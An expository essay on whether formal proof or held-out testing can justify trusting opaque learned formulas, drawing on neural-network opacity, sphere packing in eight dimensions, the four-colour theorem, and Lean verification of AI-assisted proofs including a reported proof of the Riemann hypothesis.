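# Whether formal proof or empirical validation can justify trusting learned formulas no one understands

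## What a learned formula is and what it means not to understand one

A learned formula is a rule for turning inputs into outputs. A machine determines the rule's form or constants by fitting them to data. The formula may be a one-line equation or a neural network with billions of constants. People now use learned formulas to classify images, forecast the weather and predict protein shapes, and they rely on many of them without being able to say why they work.

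Some physicists and doctors are reluctant to rely on programs whose decisions they can't explain. In 2018, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider were considering using neural networks to decide which particle collisions to keep. The philosopher Creel writes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that the experiment saves about 100 of the 600 million collisions that occur each second, and that with the new method nobody would be able to reconstruct why one was saved and another was not. Some physicists called the change "a nightmare". Creel adds that doctors often decline to use diagnostic programs that give no reasons, even programs that demonstrably reduce error.

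People might trust a learned formula that nobody can explain on two obvious grounds, formal proof and testing. A formal proof is a chain of steps from stated axioms to a conclusion, where each step follows an explicit rule and can be checked by machine. Mathematicians already accept computer-checked proofs that no one has read. Testing means running the formula on cases that were not used to learn it and counting the mistakes. Neither requires anyone to know why the formula works. How much trust either one justifies depends on what kind of thing a learned formula is and what is missing when nobody understands it.

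### A network written out

A neural network is a formula in the ordinary sense. Here is a very small one, with two inputs, x1 and x2, and one output, y:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

The expression max(0, x) gives x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. If x1 is 7 and x2 is 3, then h1 is 4, h2 is 0, and y is 4. Swapping the inputs swaps the values of h1 and h2, but y is still 4. When the inputs are equal, y is 0. The network computes |x1 − x2|, the distance between x1 and x2. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) pairs units like h1 and h2 to build absolute values into bigger networks.

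Anyone who has seen this can say why the formula works (each unit handles one ordering of the inputs and gives zero for the other) and where it would go wrong. Suppose a payroll office uses it to calculate the length of a shift from the clock hours at which it starts and ends. For a shift from 9 to 17, it correctly gives 8. For a night shift from 22 to 6, it gives 16, although the worker was there for 8 hours. Understanding a formula here means grasping why its results hold, well enough to say when it would fail and to use it in new cases.

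Larger networks repeat the pattern. In the standard kind, each unit multiplies its inputs by constants, adds the results and a further constant, and applies max(0, x) to the total (Williamson, 2023, *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?*). A row of such units is a layer, and each layer feeds the next, so a three-layer network is three nested functions: f(x) = f3(f2(f1(x))). Other designs, including the transformers behind large language models, arrange the arithmetic differently but still do arithmetic on stored constants.

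A network with a billion constants uses operations just as simple, but no one can look at its constants and work out a description like "it computes the distance". Even in the small network, the constants are a poor guide to the function, since doubling both constants inside h1 and halving the weight that h1 carries in the sum leaves every output unchanged.

Any network built from max(0, x) can also be described by listing the straight-line rule it follows in each region of its inputs, but the list can quickly become too long to write out. The two-unit network needs only two entries, one for where x1 is larger and one for where x2 is larger. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) gives three entries for a small network that solves a version of XOR, the problem of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. For m units reading n numbers, the 2013 paper puts the maximum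 number of regions at C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,n), where C(m,j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of m. A single layer of 100 units reading 10 numbers can therefore have about 19 trillion regions. The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure* raises the question of how anyone would begin to analyse a network with 7 billion constants and 50 layers. People can inspect every constant and every intermediate value, but they cannot make sense of them in that form.

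Training sets the constants. A program starts with random ones and compares the network's outputs with known right answers. It scores the mismatch with a loss function, such as the average squared difference, then nudges every constant in the direction that lowers the score. It repeats this many times, usually on a small random batch of examples each time. A low score on the training examples is weak evidence that the network works, because a network with enough constants can fit them closely, noise included, and still be useless on other data. Developers therefore keep some data aside. They use one part, the validation data, to choose between versions of the network. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) stresses that another part, the test data, should be used only on the chosen version. A held-out test measures error on data kept aside in this way.

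Williamson gives an example of how a network can fit its training data and still fail on other inputs. The task is to decide whether a string of ten binary digits contains an odd number of ones. A network trained on half of the 1,024 possible strings can learn the rule, but an ordinary network trained on a tenth of them will not reliably get the rest right. This function is unusually hard because changing any one digit changes the answer. On many practical tasks, networks do generalise well even though they have enough constants to overfit, which Williamson calls surprising.

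### Three ways of not understanding

"No one understands it" can express at least three different complaints. One is that no one can picture the object. The Gradient's example is the set of rotations in 512 dimensions. Rotations form a circle in two dimensions, but in 512 they form a curved space inside a space of 512² dimensions, where visual intuition doesn't help. Mathematicians can still reason perfectly well from the one-line definition (the 512-by-512 orthogonal matrices with determinant 1).

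Sometimes not understanding a formula means no one can read through all the steps. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Its 1977 proof used a computer to check a long list of cases. The mathematicians who wrote the program knew what it did with each case and why that case mattered, but the whole calculation is too long for anyone to check by hand.

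Sometimes not understanding a formula means that no one can say why it works. Creel points to networks that predict disease from patients' records, whose makers often cannot give a reason for a particular prediction. The formula's length is only part of the problem. Creel argues that someone could trace every unit's response to an image in a smaller network and still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each unit contributed.

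A large neural network has all of these defects at once, which is probably why people confuse them. The confusion matters for the argument from mathematics. Mathematicians have long worked with objects they cannot picture, and more recently they have accepted proofs they cannot read, but that does not mean they have accepted results nobody can explain. In the proof of the four-colour theorem, somebody could say what each step contributed to the conclusion. Conversely, some learned equations fit on one line and anyone can read them, but nobody knows why they hold.

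### Opacity

Philosophers discuss these matters using the term "opacity". Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". A process is *essentially* opaque to someone who could not know them all, given the kind of being they are. Opacity on this account depends on the person. For example, one reader of a proof may need a step spelled out that another finds too trivial to count as part of the justification. Humphreys holds that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because they run too fast and are too complex for any person or group to reproduce. Creel thinks that a program's size and complexity, not its speed, make it impossible to check, since even the simplest calculation on a modern computer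 runs too fast to follow but can be examined afterwards.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds Humphreys's definition too narrow and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This wording seems better for neural networks, because someone can have every constant of a small network and follow every multiplication without understanding why it works. Humphreys's definition doesn't specify whether the reason for the network's success is one of the "relevant elements", so it is unclear whether the definition covers that person. Humphreys later used a separate term for deep networks, "representational opacity", which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) connects with the fact that no one can really interpret the functions between the layers. It is safest to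 call a process opaque to anyone who cannot follow or cannot explain its relevant steps, even if they can see all its numbers.

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency a program can have. Functional transparency is knowing the algorithm, meaning the rules by which the program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on one particular run, with its particular data and hardware. Creel shows that a person can have one without the others. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, for instance, knew what two standard cosmology packages were supposed to compute, but when they computed the same model with both and compared the results, they found coding errors that the field had not noticed. In telescopes that hang from balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the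 data, and reading the code would not reveal that.

Engineers can read a trained network's code and constants and log every multiplication in a run, but they don't know what algorithm the constants together implement. They do know the algorithm that trained the network, but Creel warns against mistaking knowledge of the learning procedure for knowledge of what it produced. According to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), even designers with full access to the learning process may still not understand how their network learned. They can state the rule that updates the constants but may not understand the dynamics it produces.

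*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) discusses the view that none of this necessarily prevents us from showing that a black box is reliable. That may well be right, but "reliable" can mean several things.

### What one might trust a formula to do

The payroll office could have any of these in mind when it says that it trusts the two-unit network:

- "This follows from the axioms." By the rules of arithmetic, y equals |x1 − x2| for any two numbers whatever.
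- "The output stays within these limits for every input." If both clock readings lie between 0 and 24, so does y. (Researchers prove bounds of this kind for much larger networks.)
- "It is right 99% of the time on cases like these." This is a claim about the shifts people at the firm actually work.
- "It will be right here." This is a claim about one pay slip.

Suppose that one shift in a hundred runs from 22:00 to 6:00 and the others all fall within a single day. The algebra is then correct, the limits hold and the 99% is accurate, but the night worker gets paid for 16 hours instead of 8. It is therefore more useful to ask which of these claims a proof, a statistical theorem, a held-out test or a long record of use supports, and under what assumptions, than to ask whether it makes a formula trustworthy in general.

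The word "valid" also has two meanings. An argument is formally valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The following argument is an example: the network gives the difference between two clock readings; the length of a shift is the difference between its clock readings; therefore the network gives the length of the shift. The second premise is false for shifts that cross midnight, but checking the logic cannot reveal this. Predictive validity is the degree to which a formula's outputs match what happens in cases that weren't used to build it. It depends on the cases, so the same network that does well at this firm would be wrong every time at a warehouse where everyone works from 22:00 to 6:00.

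Testing still requires argument, because a test score has to be connected to whatever people conclude from it. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) write this connection as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured performance M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, implies the inference I. Their most modest inference is from the error on a test set to the average error on further cases from the same source. Even this assumes that the test data are independent of the models, that the cases are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and that there are enough of them. Any stronger conclusion needs further assumptions, which the score cannot supply. In the payroll office, the formula would get close to 99% of a thousand randomly chosen shifts right, and the office could reasonably expect about the same for next month's shifts if the rota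 doesn't change. But this figure is an average, so the office could not use it to identify which pay slips are wrong.

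## Proving facts about objects no one can picture

Mathematicians routinely prove facts about spaces of more than three dimensions, which nobody can picture. They can do this because a point in n-dimensional space is a list of n numbers, and they can calculate the distance between two points by squaring the differences between matching coordinates, adding the squares and taking the square root.

### Spheres in a box

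Four circles of radius 1 fit in a square with sides of length 4 centred at the origin, with their centres at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A circle in the middle that just touches all four has a radius of about 0.41. Eight spheres of radius 1 fit into a cube with sides of length 4 in the same way, and the sphere between them has a radius of about 0.73. In n dimensions there are 2^n corner spheres, whose centres are the points with every coordinate equal to 1 or −1. The central sphere touches the faces of the box in nine dimensions and sticks out in ten, although someone looking at the drawings might expect the corner spheres to always keep it inside.

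The proof has three steps:

1. The centre of each corner sphere has n coordinates, and the square of each is 1. Its distance from the middle of the box is therefore √n.
2. Two spheres touch from outside when the distance between their centres equals the sum of their radii. The radius r of the central sphere must therefore satisfy r + 1 = √n, so r = √n − 1.
3. The point (r, 0, …, 0) lies on the central sphere. The box contains only points whose coordinates all lie between −2 and 2, so this point is outside when r is greater than 2, which happens when n is greater than 9.

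None of these steps uses a picture, and anyone who knows school algebra can check them. They also explain the result. Adding dimensions moves the corner spheres further from the middle, but the faces of the box stay at a distance of 2. In ten dimensions, the corners of the box are about 6.3 from the middle, and the central sphere has a radius of about 2.16, so it extends past the faces. From 1,206 dimensions onwards, the central sphere has a larger volume than the box.

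### The case against pictures

In the nineteenth century, mathematicians discovered that pictures could mislead them even about curves on a flat page. A continuous curve is, roughly, one without jumps. Any such curve that a person can draw has a tangent at almost every point, and many mathematicians assumed that all continuous curves did. In 1872, Karl Weierstrass presented a counterexample to the Berlin Academy, which he made by adding up infinitely many waves:

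W(x) = cos(πx) + a cos(bπx) + a² cos(b²πx) + …

Suppose a is 1/2 and b is 13. Each wave is half as high as the one before, so the sum settles on a definite value everywhere and has no jumps. But each wave is 6.5 times as steep as the one before. Weierstrass proved that the steep parts don't cancel out, so the curve has no tangent anywhere. Nobody can draw it, because a drawing can show only the first few waves.

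The Viennese mathematician Hans Hahn used this curve and others like it in a 1933 lecture, *The Crisis in Intuition*. He also used Giuseppe Peano's continuous curve that passes through every point of a square. Hahn concluded that what people call intuition is largely a habit formed from familiar objects, and that mathematics should rest on logic instead.

David Hilbert had already shown how this might work for geometry. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Venkatesh recalls a remark attributed to Hilbert that one should be able to replace "point, line, plane" with "table, chair, beer glass". If a proof uses only the axioms, it doesn't matter what the words call to mind. Venkatesh also gives the obvious reply, which goes back to Henri Poincaré, that people who learned geometry this way would never understand it.

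Philosophers have since defended a role for visual thinking. Paolo Mancosu has traced its return to favour in the late twentieth century, partly because of computer graphics. In the 1980s, David Hoffman and William Meeks studied computer images of a surface that Celso Costa had described by equations. The images showed symmetries they had not noticed in the equations, which helped them prove that the surface never crosses itself. Marcus Giaquinto, in *Visual Thinking in Mathematics* (2007), argues that people can discover truths by visual means and that a diagram can sometimes contribute to a proof. He is more cautious about calculus, where the visual idea of a continuous curve (one drawn without lifting the pencil) doesn't match the definition, which Weierstrass's curve satisfies even though no pencil could trace it.

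Pictures can also help with things that nobody can see. Mathematicians often treat functions as points in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Venkatesh gives an example with three functions, f, g and h. If f is at most 1 away from g, and g is at most 1 away from h, then f is at most 2 away from h. If the distance from f to h is exactly 2, g must be halfway between them. This is obvious when one imagines three points in ordinary space, but laborious to work out with integrals. The drawing of four circles in a square helps in a similar way. It suggests the equation r + 1 = √n, which is right in every dimension, but a proof is needed to separate this from the drawing's false suggestion that the central sphere will stay in the box.

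### Packing spheres in eight dimensions

A much harder problem is finding the largest fraction of space that equal balls can fill without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is about 74%, which greengrocers achieve when they stack oranges in a pyramid. One way to build a packing in each higher dimension is to stack layers of the best packing from the dimension below, but Cohn (2016) notes in *A conceptual breakthrough in sphere packing* that by ten dimensions this method gives a worse packing than the best one known.

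Eight dimensions are special for a reason that resembles the spheres in the box. Consider all the points whose eight coordinates are whole numbers with an even sum. The closest of these points are √2 apart, so balls of radius √2/2 centered on them touch without overlapping. The point (½, …, ½) is also √2 from the nearest of them, so another ball of the same size just fits there. In n dimensions this distance is √n/2, so the gap is too small when n is less than 8. Adding ½ to every coordinate therefore gives a second copy of the arrangement that fits into the gaps of the first. Together the two copies form the E8 lattice. It has one ball per unit of volume, so the fraction of space it fills is the volume of one ball, π⁴/384, or about 0.2537.

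It is much harder to prove that no other arrangement does better, because there are infinitely many and most have no pattern. In 2003, Cohn and Noam Elkies found a way to deal with all of them at once. It requires a smooth function f that fades quickly with distance, together with its Fourier transform f̂, which records how much of each wave f contains. The functions must satisfy three conditions for some distance r:

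- f(0) and f̂(0) are equal and positive.
- f(x) is zero or negative whenever x is at least r from the origin.
- f̂(y) is zero or positive everywhere.

If such a function exists, no packing in that dimension can fill a larger fraction of space than the volume of a ball of radius r/2.

The argument is short for a lattice, where the balls sit on a regular grid. The grid is scaled so that the nearest centres are r apart, and V is the volume of space per ball. By Poisson summation, a standard result, the sum of f over all the centres equals 1/V times the sum of f̂ over a related grid. On the left, every term except f(0) is zero or negative, so the sum is at most f(0). On the right, every term is zero or positive, so the total is at least f̂(0)/V. Since f(0) equals f̂(0), V must be at least 1, and the fraction of space the balls fill is at most the volume of one ball. Cohn extends this to patterns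 that repeat several balls at a time, which can come arbitrarily close to the best possible density.

To prove that E8 is the best packing, someone had to find a function that satisfies the conditions with r equal to √2. Computer searches came extremely close. *The sphere packing problem in dimension 8* (Viazovska, 2016) reports that the 2003 upper bound was 1.000001 times the density of E8. That bound was a theorem, so mathematicians already knew that no packing could be denser than E8 by more than about one part in a million. By 2016, Cohn could list the density of E8 as 0.253669507, rounded down, and the upper bound as 0.253669508, rounded up. Researchers could compute the missing function to fifty decimal places, and Cohn writes that they had no doubt it existed.

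They still had no proof. Cohn asks why the match couldn't hold for a hundred decimal places and then give way to random noise. He also gives an example of a pattern that fails. The right value of r² is 2 in eight dimensions and 4 in 24, but the computed value in 16 dimensions is about 3.0253, rather than the 3 one might guess.

Viazovska found an exact formula for the function in eight dimensions. For distances r greater than √2, her function g is

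g(r) = (π/2160) × sin²(πr²/2) × ∫ A(t) e^(−πr²t) dt,

where t runs from 0 to infinity. The squared sine is zero when r² is an even whole number and positive otherwise. This is just what E8 requires, because the distances between its points are √2, √4, √6 and so on, and the argument above only gives an exact answer if f is zero at all of them. Viazovska then showed that A(t) is always negative, so g is never positive beyond √2. A similar formula deals with the Fourier transform. She built A from modular forms, which are functions with very rigid symmetries that number theorists had long used to study lattices. To check its sign, she used interval arithmetic, a way of computing with ranges that are guaranteed to contain the true values.

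According to Cohn, several people understood the proof within days. Within a week, he and three colleagues had worked with Viazovska to adapt it to 24 dimensions.

### Checking the proof in Lean

In 2024, Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan began translating the eight-dimensional proof into Lean, a proof assistant in which a small part called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team wrote definitions, proved many of the intermediate results and planned the rest in detail. In February 2026, an AI system called Gauss completed the proof in five days, expanding the project from about 20,000 lines of code to 80,000. Gauss then formalised the 24-dimensional proof in two weeks, according to *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) by Math, Inc.,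 the company that made it. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* reports that the company gave Gauss only the original paper for the 24-dimensional proof.

The final statement in Lean is one line, which equates the "sphere packing constant" in dimension 8 with the density of the E8 packing. Lean works only from written definitions. In the code, a packing is a set of centres and a positive number such that any two centres are at least that far apart, and the team defined balls and density separately. The final line and these definitions form the specification, the exact statement that the proof establishes. The kernel can confirm that the statement follows from the axioms, but people have to read the definitions to check that they match the intended meaning of "density".

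Avigad's *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) points out that the project's participants wanted to better understand Viazovska's theorem, which nobody doubted, and to build tools for later work. Gauss met these aims only in part. Hariharan and colleagues write that they are still working out how closely its code follows the intended proof, and that the code is repetitive and sometimes proves trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2. The formal proof made mathematicians more certain of a theorem they already understood, but they had to study the code to learn anything more from it.

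### What proof adds to checking cases

The numerical evidence about E8 turned out to be right, as such evidence often does. But in some well-known cases, a pattern holds for hundreds of millions of examples and then fails.

In 1919, George Pólya conjectured that among the whole numbers from 1 up to any limit of 2 or more, at least half have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (so 8, which is 2 × 2 × 2, has three). Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture must fail somewhere, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka found that it first fails at 906,150,257.

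The conjecture fails for most stopping points from there to 906,488,079, but these failures make up less than 0.04% of all stopping points up to that number. Someone who had tested a random sample of all those points could have correctly concluded that the conjecture was nearly always true in that range, but no sample could have established Pólya's claim, which was about every number.

The second case is the logarithmic integral, li(x), a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to x. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the formula gives about 78,628. The estimate is slightly too high for every value anyone has computed, and Jan Büthe has confirmed that this holds up to 10^19. Yet John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the estimate switches between too high and too low infinitely often.

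The number of primes up to x falls short of li(x) by about √x/ln x, plus or minus the combined effect of infinitely many waves. The waves usually cancel enough for the shortfall to remain. Littlewood proved that they sometimes line up and outweigh it, but his proof didn't give an example. In 1933, Stanley Skewes showed that the first reversal comes before 10^10^10^34 if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of that hypothesis in November 2026. Mathematicians after Skewes located a reversal near 1.4 × 10^316.

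The waves also explain why the calculations were poor evidence. The peaks that Littlewood's argument guarantees grow, relative to the shortfall, only as fast as ln ln ln x, which is about 1.3 when x is 10^19 and still only 1.9 when x is 10^316. Someone who understood this would not expect to learn much from checking another billion cases. A proof can cover all the numbers that nobody will ever reach, and this one also helps people judge how much evidence the reachable numbers provide.

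### Whether learned formulas are like E8

These examples suggest an argument for trusting neural networks. Mathematicians rely on theorems about E8 even though nobody can picture it, so perhaps people can rely on a network even though they can't picture what its billions of constants do.

This comparison has some merit, since researchers study networks with tools that mathematicians developed for spaces they couldn't visualise, as The Gradient describes. One such tool is intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which a set of data varies. Points on a circle, for example, have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though each takes two coordinates to write down. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset seems to be correlated with how easily networks generalise from it. But researchers found this by measuring particular datasets, and it might not hold for others. Viazovska's theorem has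 no exceptions, because it follows from the definitions of a packing and of E8.

The definition of a mathematical object determines the answer to every question about it, including questions nobody can answer. Cohn wrote in 2016 that mathematicians couldn't even predict whether the densest packings in high dimensions are orderly or disordered. The answer is still fixed, and no future observation could change it. In the same way, a network's constants and the rules for combining them determine what it computes. They already determine whether its output can exceed 10 for inputs in a certain range, and a proof might reveal the answer.

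People usually want to know something else about a network, such as whether it will identify tumours or predict tomorrow's rain. They can't work this out from its constants alone. Someone could know every mathematical fact about the two-unit payroll network and still not know how often it will get a shift right, because that depends on the rota.

The comparison also doesn't show that people can do without understanding. Mathematicians can't see E8, but they know a lot about why it behaves as it does. They can construct it in a few lines, explain why the extra balls fit in eight dimensions and not in seven, and work out where Viazovska's function has to be zero. They used what they had learned to solve the problem in 24 dimensions, and they know that the method doesn't give an exact answer in 16. *From sphere packing to Fourier interpolation* (2024) credits Viazovska's proof with dispelling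 the fear that packing in higher dimensions might be "beyond human understanding". Mathematicians understand E8 without being able to picture it, but people often can neither picture nor understand a large neural network. A mathematical precedent for trusting something that nobody understands would have to come from proofs that nobody has been able to follow.

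## Computer proofs too long for anyone to read

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken finished their computer proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976, and philosophers have argued ever since about what kind of knowledge it gives. Appel and Haken at least knew what their program was doing, but in November 2026, experts in Lean certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could read in full and not even its author could explain.

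### What the computer checked in 1976

Philosophers' accounts of the four-colour proof are often loose. Duede and Davey write in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that the computer verified that each of 1,834 graphs could be coloured with four colours. A graph here is a map redrawn as dots, one for each country, with lines between neighbours. Checking that each graph could be coloured would have been easy, because each one is small. Appel and Haken needed to know how each small piece could fit into a larger map, which was harder to work out.

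Their argument starts by supposing that some maps need five colours. One of these must have the fewest countries, so four colours are enough for any map with fewer. They aim to show that this smallest five-colour map can't exist.

Alfred Kempe had used the same strategy in 1879. Suppose the smallest map that needs five colours contains a country with four neighbours. Without that country, the rest of the map can be coloured with four colours. If the neighbours use only three of them, the missing country can have the fourth. Otherwise the neighbours are, say, red, green, blue and yellow, in that order around the gap. A chain of connected red and blue countries starts at the red neighbour. If the chain doesn't reach the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue along it turns the red neighbour blue and frees red for the missing country. If the chain does reach the blue neighbour, it cuts the green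 neighbour off from the yellow one, so swapping green and yellow on the green neighbour's side frees green instead. Four colours are enough in each case, so the smallest map that needs five can't contain a country with four neighbours.

Every map has at least one country with five neighbours or fewer, and countries with fewer than four are easy to deal with. That left Kempe with the cases of four and five neighbours. He thought he had solved both, and mathematicians believed him for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in the case of five.

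Instead of the country with five neighbours, Appel and Haken used a list of 1,834 larger clusters. They checked by hand that any smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of these clusters. The computer then checked that it couldn't contain any of them. For each cluster, the program went through the possible colourings of the ring of countries around it and checked that each could continue into the cluster, either directly or after swaps like Kempe's. For some clusters, the program also had to put a simpler piece in place of the cluster to limit the colourings that the ring could have. The largest rings had 14 countries and 199,291 colourings, not counting those that differ only in which colour is which. The calculation took more than a month of computer time.

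In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, found an error in the part of the proof that people had checked by hand. Appel and Haken later corrected it.

### Experiment or reasoning

In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour proof had made mathematics an empirical subject. As Duede and Davey reconstruct the argument, nobody can go through the whole calculation, so anyone who believes the theorem must rely on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results. That premise is about equipment, and people can only learn it from experience. Tymoczko accepted that mathematicians knew the theorem, but he thought they knew it much as a chemist knows the result of an experiment. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed in 1980, but added that mathematics had always been partly empirical.

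Tyler Burge replied in 1998 with a comparison to memory. Someone in the middle of a long proof may remember that she has already proved a minor result and carry on. She hasn't done an experiment on her brain, and her proof doesn't include a premise about how good her memory is. Burge holds that people are entitled to rely on memory unless they have a reason to doubt it. What they learn this way can still be *a priori*, meaning its justification doesn't depend on experience, though it can be wrong because people misremember.

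According to Burge, Appel and Haken's computer did the reasoning they would have done themselves, only faster. They had to test the program, and in Burge's view the tests showed that the machine could do this reasoning for them. But he holds that they inferred the four-color theorem from the reasoning, not from the tests.

He contrasts this with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has always been right, people have good reason to believe the next claim, but only because of that track record.

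A trained neural network is in much the same position as the genius. Duede and Davey build on Burge's view in three steps:

1. A program is "mathematically transparent" to people who know what procedure it follows and how the code carries it out. Such a program extends their reasoning, so they can know a theorem a priori from its output. Appel and Haken's program qualifies, because they could have said at any moment which case it was considering and what it was doing with it.
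2. Suppose someone trains a network to sort graphs into those that can be coloured with four colours and those that can't. It makes no mistakes on graphs kept out of its training, and it then classifies all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's graphs as colourable. Nobody knows what procedure it follows, so it hasn't carried out anyone's reasoning. Its record gives people strong inductive evidence, but they don't know the theorem a priori.
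3. Suppose an opaque system writes out a proof and a transparent checker accepts it. The checker carries out reasoning that people understand. They can therefore know the theorem a priori, even if the proof is too long to read and nobody knows how the system found it.

The network's record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the theorem depends on all 1,834 answers being right. If a network gets one graph in a thousand wrong, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 16% chance of getting them all right. For a 95% chance, its error rate would have to be no more than about one in 36,000.

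Someone who sides with Tymoczko can question the comparison with memory. Nobody can reason without memory, so a person who insisted on testing it first could never begin. But people can reason without computers, and they can test a computer without relying on it. So perhaps they need evidence that a computer is reliable before they trust it, even though they need none for memory.

Transparency also depends on the person. Appel and Haken understood their own program, but most people who believe a theorem because Lean accepted it have never read Lean's kernel. They rely on the people who have read it and on its record so far, which sounds very like Tymoczko's premise. (In other work, with Silvia De Toffoli, Duede denies that an unintelligible proof is a full proof.)

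These objections weaken the contrast between the program and the network less. Even if both give only empirical knowledge, someone who reads the four-colour program can see why its answers ought to be right, whereas the only reason to trust the network's answers is that its earlier ones were right. The first is the better kind of reason, and a good checker provides it whatever system produced the proof.

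### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians rarely write out every step of a proof, but a proof assistant requires them to. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, by Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, describes a striking difference between how a proof is defined in theory and how mathematicians use it in practice. A published proof leaves out the steps that an expert reader should be able to fill in, and the referees have to judge whether such a reader could.

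Lean treats proofs as data. A proof of "A and B" is a pair (a, b), where a is a proof of A and b is a proof of B. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a small program that takes any such pair and returns (b, a). Lean's kernel only has to confirm that the program returns the right kind of pair. If someone wrote (a, b) by mistake, the kernel would reject it, because the first place needs a proof of B. Longer proofs combine huge numbers of these programs, but the kernel checks them all by the same few rules.

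Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* discusses the worry that one computer is checking another's work. Lean's kernel helps to answer this because it doesn't use any information about how someone found the proof. It also applies fixed rules literally, whereas modern AI models are statistical. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

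Georges Gonthier used the proof assistant Coq to verify the four-colour theorem in 2004, including the part that Appel and Haken had checked by hand. Buzzard, in *The rise of formalism in mathematics*, lists this with several similar achievements and notes that mathematicians hardly reacted. They already believed the theorem, and many knew how the proof worked.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

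Each wave in the difference between li(x) and the true number of primes comes from a zero of the zeta function. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros have real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If he was right, none of the waves grows faster than about √x, and the number of primes stays as close to li(x) as it can.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library, but no paper. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) puts the library at 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) reports that volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the library and found no comments.

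The note describes the mathematics only in fragments. Maier explains that the argument derives from Stepanov's method, which was used to prove a similar hypothesis about curves over finite number systems. The method uses polynomials that are zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of such repeated zeros, and Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating them through a long chain of "theta lifts", which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another.

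The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed the statement. They based their "full confidence" on four checks.

They began with the statement the code was supposed to prove. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it. In this statement, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one. The statement excludes 1 so that this assigned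 value makes no difference. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the statement.

Dozens of people then compiled the library without errors. They all obtained the same raw proof file.

The volunteers also had to rule out that Alpöge's files, deliberately or by accident, used a familiar name for something else. They wrote a separate file that stated the hypothesis using only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library matched that statement exactly.

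Finally, Lean's kernel and several independent checkers went through the raw proof, which contains no code that could run and interfere with the checking. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. Head Topics reports that con-leche accepted the proof in about three minutes and that another checker, nanoda, took about 28. The checker lean4lean reached its step limit on five of the files but accepted them after Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, raised the limit.

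A proof's assumptions also matter. Anyone can "prove" a theorem in Lean by adding it as an axiom, or leave a gap by writing "sorry" where a step should be. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports his own check at the University of Waterloo, which included searching all the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. The results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda checked all 1,484,729 declarations used in the results.

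The library proves the Riemann hypothesis and four versions of the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these functions to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 …, just as they use the zeta function to study all primes. They often use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a claim about much wider families of functions, and that claim remains unproved.

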